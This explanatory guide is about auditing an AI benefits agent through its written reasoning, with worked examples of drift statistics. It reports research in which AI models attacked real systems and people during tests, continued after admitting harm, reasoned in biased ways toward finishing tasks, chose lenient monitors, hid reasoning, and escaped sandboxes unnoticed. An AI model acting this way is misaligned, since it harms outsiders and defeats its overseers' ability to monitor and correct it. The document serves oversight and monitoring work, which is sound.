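When a search finds a bad decision, the office has to work out why the agent made it, because the cause determines who else the fault may have harmed. The agent's written reasoning is the obvious place to look, since it is the most informative part of a trace. A caseworker learns more from "income slightly over limit; no dependants listed" than from "denied".

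People disagree about how far to trust a model's written reasoning. A model can leave out something that affected its decision, or write a justification for what it would have done anyway. But an auditor who ignores the reasoning may miss changes that appear nowhere else.

### The same decisions on different grounds

Suppose the agent denies 2,500 requests a week in both March and June, but the main reasons it gives have changed:

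| Main stated reason | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Income over the limit | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Missing document | 500 | 600 |
| Application looks suspicious | 100 | 400 |
| Other | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,500 |

A chart of all denials would show no change, but denials for suspicion rose by about 14 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. A caseworker can read some of the 400 traces to see what the agent flagged as suspicious. The rise deserves investigation even if the stated reasons are incomplete.

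There is also evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps to catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning usually made a model easier to monitor. The paper argues that reasoning is useful if it helps a reader identify something that matters about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, even if it doesn't faithfully describe everything inside the model.

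In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also recommend monitoring written reasoning. They warn that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and that the opportunity is fragile because developers' choices could make the reasoning less revealing.

### Measuring drift in stated reasons

Advaith Narayanan and Sriram Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks track their agents' stated reasoning over time. In their example, an agent keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. Their method has four steps:

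1. Before the agent goes live, collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning, and have people confirm that at least a tenth of them are acceptable.
2. Convert each sample into a vector, and average the vectors to get a baseline, **g**.
3. Once the agent is in use, average the vectors for its latest 100 pieces of reasoning to get **p**.
4. Measure the angle between the two averages.

The drift score is one minus the cosine of that angle:

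D = 1 − (**g** · **p**) / (|**g**| |**p**|)

D is zero when the averages point in the same direction, and grows as their directions diverge. To set a limit, the bank repeatedly draws one random sample of 500 and another of 100 from the approved reasoning, and calculates how large D gets by chance. These sample sizes have to match those used in live monitoring. When Narayanan and Nagaraj compared two halves of 250 instead, the limit was too strict and flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time, because an average of 250 is less noisy than an average of 100.

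A score slightly above the limit sends a sample of traces to a person. A score more than 1.5 times the limit, or a flag that stays open too long, suspends the agent.

In a simulation, the method passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven altered ones. But the vectors were synthetic, so no language model wrote any of the reasoning, and the simulated drift was large. The result supports the statistics but doesn't establish that a real agent's growing suspicion of some applicants would move the average far enough to detect.

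A change that affects few people could easily have too little effect on the average to be noticed. Suppose the reasoning in 5% of the office's cases changes completely, so that the vectors for those cases point at right angles to the rest. If the two groups' average vectors are equally long, D rises by only about 0.001. In the simulation, comparable agents that hadn't changed already scored about 0.015, and the limit was about 0.02. The office could reduce the noise by comparing thousands of traces instead of 100, and it should also calculate D separately for groups such as Spanish-speaking applicants.

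A new model version may also phrase the same reasons differently, which can cause false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard the baseline and build a new one. This prevents the false alarms, but it also removes the comparison with the old version when the office needs it most. Counts of reasons by category, like those in the table above, should be less affected by changes in phrasing, as long as people check the categories on traces from both versions.

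Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. They call drift in stated reasoning a "monitorable proxy". A large, lasting shift warrants a review, but a steady score isn't proof that the agent's hidden reasons have stayed the same. They therefore intend the method to be used alongside tests of the agent's decisions.

### How Anthropic changed its reading of the incidents

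On 30 July 2026, Anthropic first described its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests and called them closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that reading on 9 September. It wrote that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had been too definite about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

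Four methods led to the revision:

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Staff compare the model's reasoning with the actions it took | Models don't write down everything that affects them |
| Follow-up questions | Staff cut the transcript off partway, insert a question and collect the model's answers | The wording affects the answers, which may be biased too |
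| Re-running with edited evidence | Staff change what the model has seen, restart it from that point and count how often it acts the same way | The scene is artificial, and earlier bad actions in the transcript may encourage more |
| Examining internal activations | Tools translate the numbers inside the model into words | The tools can invent explanations, and their results are hard to interpret |

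Anthropic trusts the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience with them. But both depend on the model's account of itself, which may be wrong. Re-running doesn't depend on that account, so it is the better test of a stated reason. AI graders classified much of the output for all four methods, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

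Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only 1% as real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but didn't do so during the task.

The model's answers to follow-up questions depended on when and how staff asked. Shortly after it committed to uploading a malicious package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when staff described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise.

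The edited re-runs are the strongest evidence against the July reading. When signs that the system was real were added just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it took out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. If the model's stated belief had been driving its behaviour, that share should have fallen sharply.

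The belief did have some effect, though. When Anthropic added a line clearly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's limits made the model stop 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. The model's own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue.

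The evidence from inside the model is weaker. One tool produced explanations describing the environment as real for 19% of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic considers this inconclusive.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Its reasoning was also biased, since it classed 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each piece alone. But its stated belief did affect its actions. In the original incident, it stopped after recognising a real company's name. When staff replayed that moment unchanged, it stopped in 5.5% of runs. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

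Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the site in about two-thirds of runs. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it had permission, as its reasoning implied. But its confidence that it had permission was fragile, because although it answered that it had authorisation 75% of the time, it always conceded that nobody had granted it when staff asked who had.

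Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth. That model never called its environment simulated, but 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

All these models wrote some version of "this is part of the exercise". That sentence was a fairly good guide to what would stop Opus 4.7 but a poor guide to what would stop Mythos 5, and nobody could have learned this difference by reading the traces. A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI monitor that reads it.

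### Answers that don't match actions

AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about the separate incident in AISI's own tests, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model carried forward to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test.

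When asked after about four additions, the model usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. After all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued after acknowledging that they would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat a good answer about a situation as evidence of how a model will behave in it.

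Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Ordinary errors would have supported each answer some of the time, so this is good evidence that a wish to finish the task, or something that works like a wish, was shaping the reasoning.

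When models went ahead with the attack, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A monitor that searched only for such mentions would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

The same study also gives a good reason to read a model's reasoning. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, several models sometimes held back from the attack. Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to register an account. The actions look the same, but the stated reasons suggest different predictions about what each model would do if the obstacles disappeared.

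Reviewers can test a model's stated reason against patterns across many cases, without access to the model's internals. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools to report their own misbehaviour to either an AI monitor or a person. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and none of the serious ones. In further tests that required or rewarded using the tools, most models preferred the AI monitor and wrote that it was more efficient and less of a burden on people.

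Golchin and Wetter then let the models choose between the AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human reviewers, whose descriptions were otherwise identical. The models chose the AI monitor or the junior reviewer, and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models were looking for the most lenient monitor, though a model that considered its lapse trivial might also choose a junior reviewer. But the reason the models gave doesn't easily explain why they avoided the lead reviewer.

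### How training can hide misconduct

*Monitoring Monitorability* warns that changes in how developers train models could make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. An operator could cause the same problem by retraining an existing model. For example, if caseworkers give low marks to traces with embarrassing reasoning and the office retrains the agent on those marks, the agent might learn to stop writing such reasoning while still acting on it.

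Suppose the agent skips the tax register in 1,000 cases a week both before and after the retraining, but the share of skips it leaves out of its written reasoning rises from 10% to 40%. A monitor that relies on the reasoning would count 900 skipped checks a week before the retraining and 600 after it. The office would report that skipped checks had fallen by a third, although the actual number hadn't changed.

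It is safer to correct the agent's actions and not its written reasoning, for example by blocking any denial until the agent has opened the tax register.

### Weaker monitoring and suspicion of tests

A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. AISI tracks monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected in May.

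*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing can also leave more out of its trace. A benefits decision probably needs much less than 40 minutes of thought, so such a model might leave out all of the reasoning behind one.

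Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI found this only in tests with explicit instructions, so the finding doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Monitoring a model's actions instead of its reasoning is also getting harder. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

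A model's suspicion that it is being tested also affects what its reasoning is worth, and the result depends on how researchers measure it:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote during the task that it might be in an alignment test | Mythos 5 | 2% of runs |
| Identified the task as an alignment test when asked about its purpose | Mythos 5 | 45% of answers |
| Considered that it might be in an alignment test | Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% of cases |
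| Internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% of audit transcripts |

The first two figures come from Järviniemi and colleagues, and the third comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The fourth is from Anthropic, as reported in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figures come from different tests, so the rise from 2% to 96% doesn't show a trend. The gap between 2% and 45% also doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was hiding its suspicions, because asking a model about a task's purpose can lead it to consider for the first time that the task might be a test.

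Newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders less often in AISI's scenarios, but they also recognised the test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether this recognition explained the better behaviour. By Anthropic's internal measure, test awareness was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

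### Inferences an operator can make

The agent's written reasoning alone can justify opening an investigation. If the agent writes that it will skip the tax register to save time, a caseworker should look at the case, whether or not the statement is accurate. A shift in stated reasons across hundreds of traces deserves the same attention. But written reasoning alone can't clear the agent, and the absence of a bad motive from the text is especially weak evidence that the agent had none.

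| In the agent's reasoning | Evidence that would support or refute it |
|---|---|
| "I checked the income against the tax register" | The tool call and the figure it returned |
| "Denied because the payslip is missing" | Re-runs of the same application with a payslip added |
| No mention of the applicant's foreign name | Re-runs with only the name changed |
| "The family can manage without this grant" | The family's later rent arrears, or an appeal |

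The office could also test whether the agent's reasoning has become less informative since March. It would take 200 invented applications and run each one ten times with a foreign bank account and ten times with a local one, on both the March version and the June version. The re-runs would show which decisions the foreign account had changed. A reader who doesn't know the results or the version would then read one piece of reasoning for each application, and judge whether the account had affected the decision. The results might look like this:

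| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the account changed | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, the reader identified | 32 (80%) | 16 (40%) |
| Decisions that the account didn't change | 160 | 160 |
| Of these, the reader wrongly suspected | 8 (5%) | 8 (5%) |

The second pair of rows matters because an agent that mentioned the bank account in every case would make the first pair look perfect. The reader's hit rate exceeds the false alarm rate by 75 percentage points in March and by 35 in June. That fall is about four standard errors, so the June version's reasoning is less informative about this influence. The reader should also judge the same cases from the actions alone, to measure how much the reasoning adds.

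The foreign account changed 40 decisions in each month, and the office would have to correct them all regardless of what the agent had written. An auditor who relied on the agent's written reasoning would have found 32 of these decisions in March and 16 in June, and might have reported that the agent was treating people more fairly.
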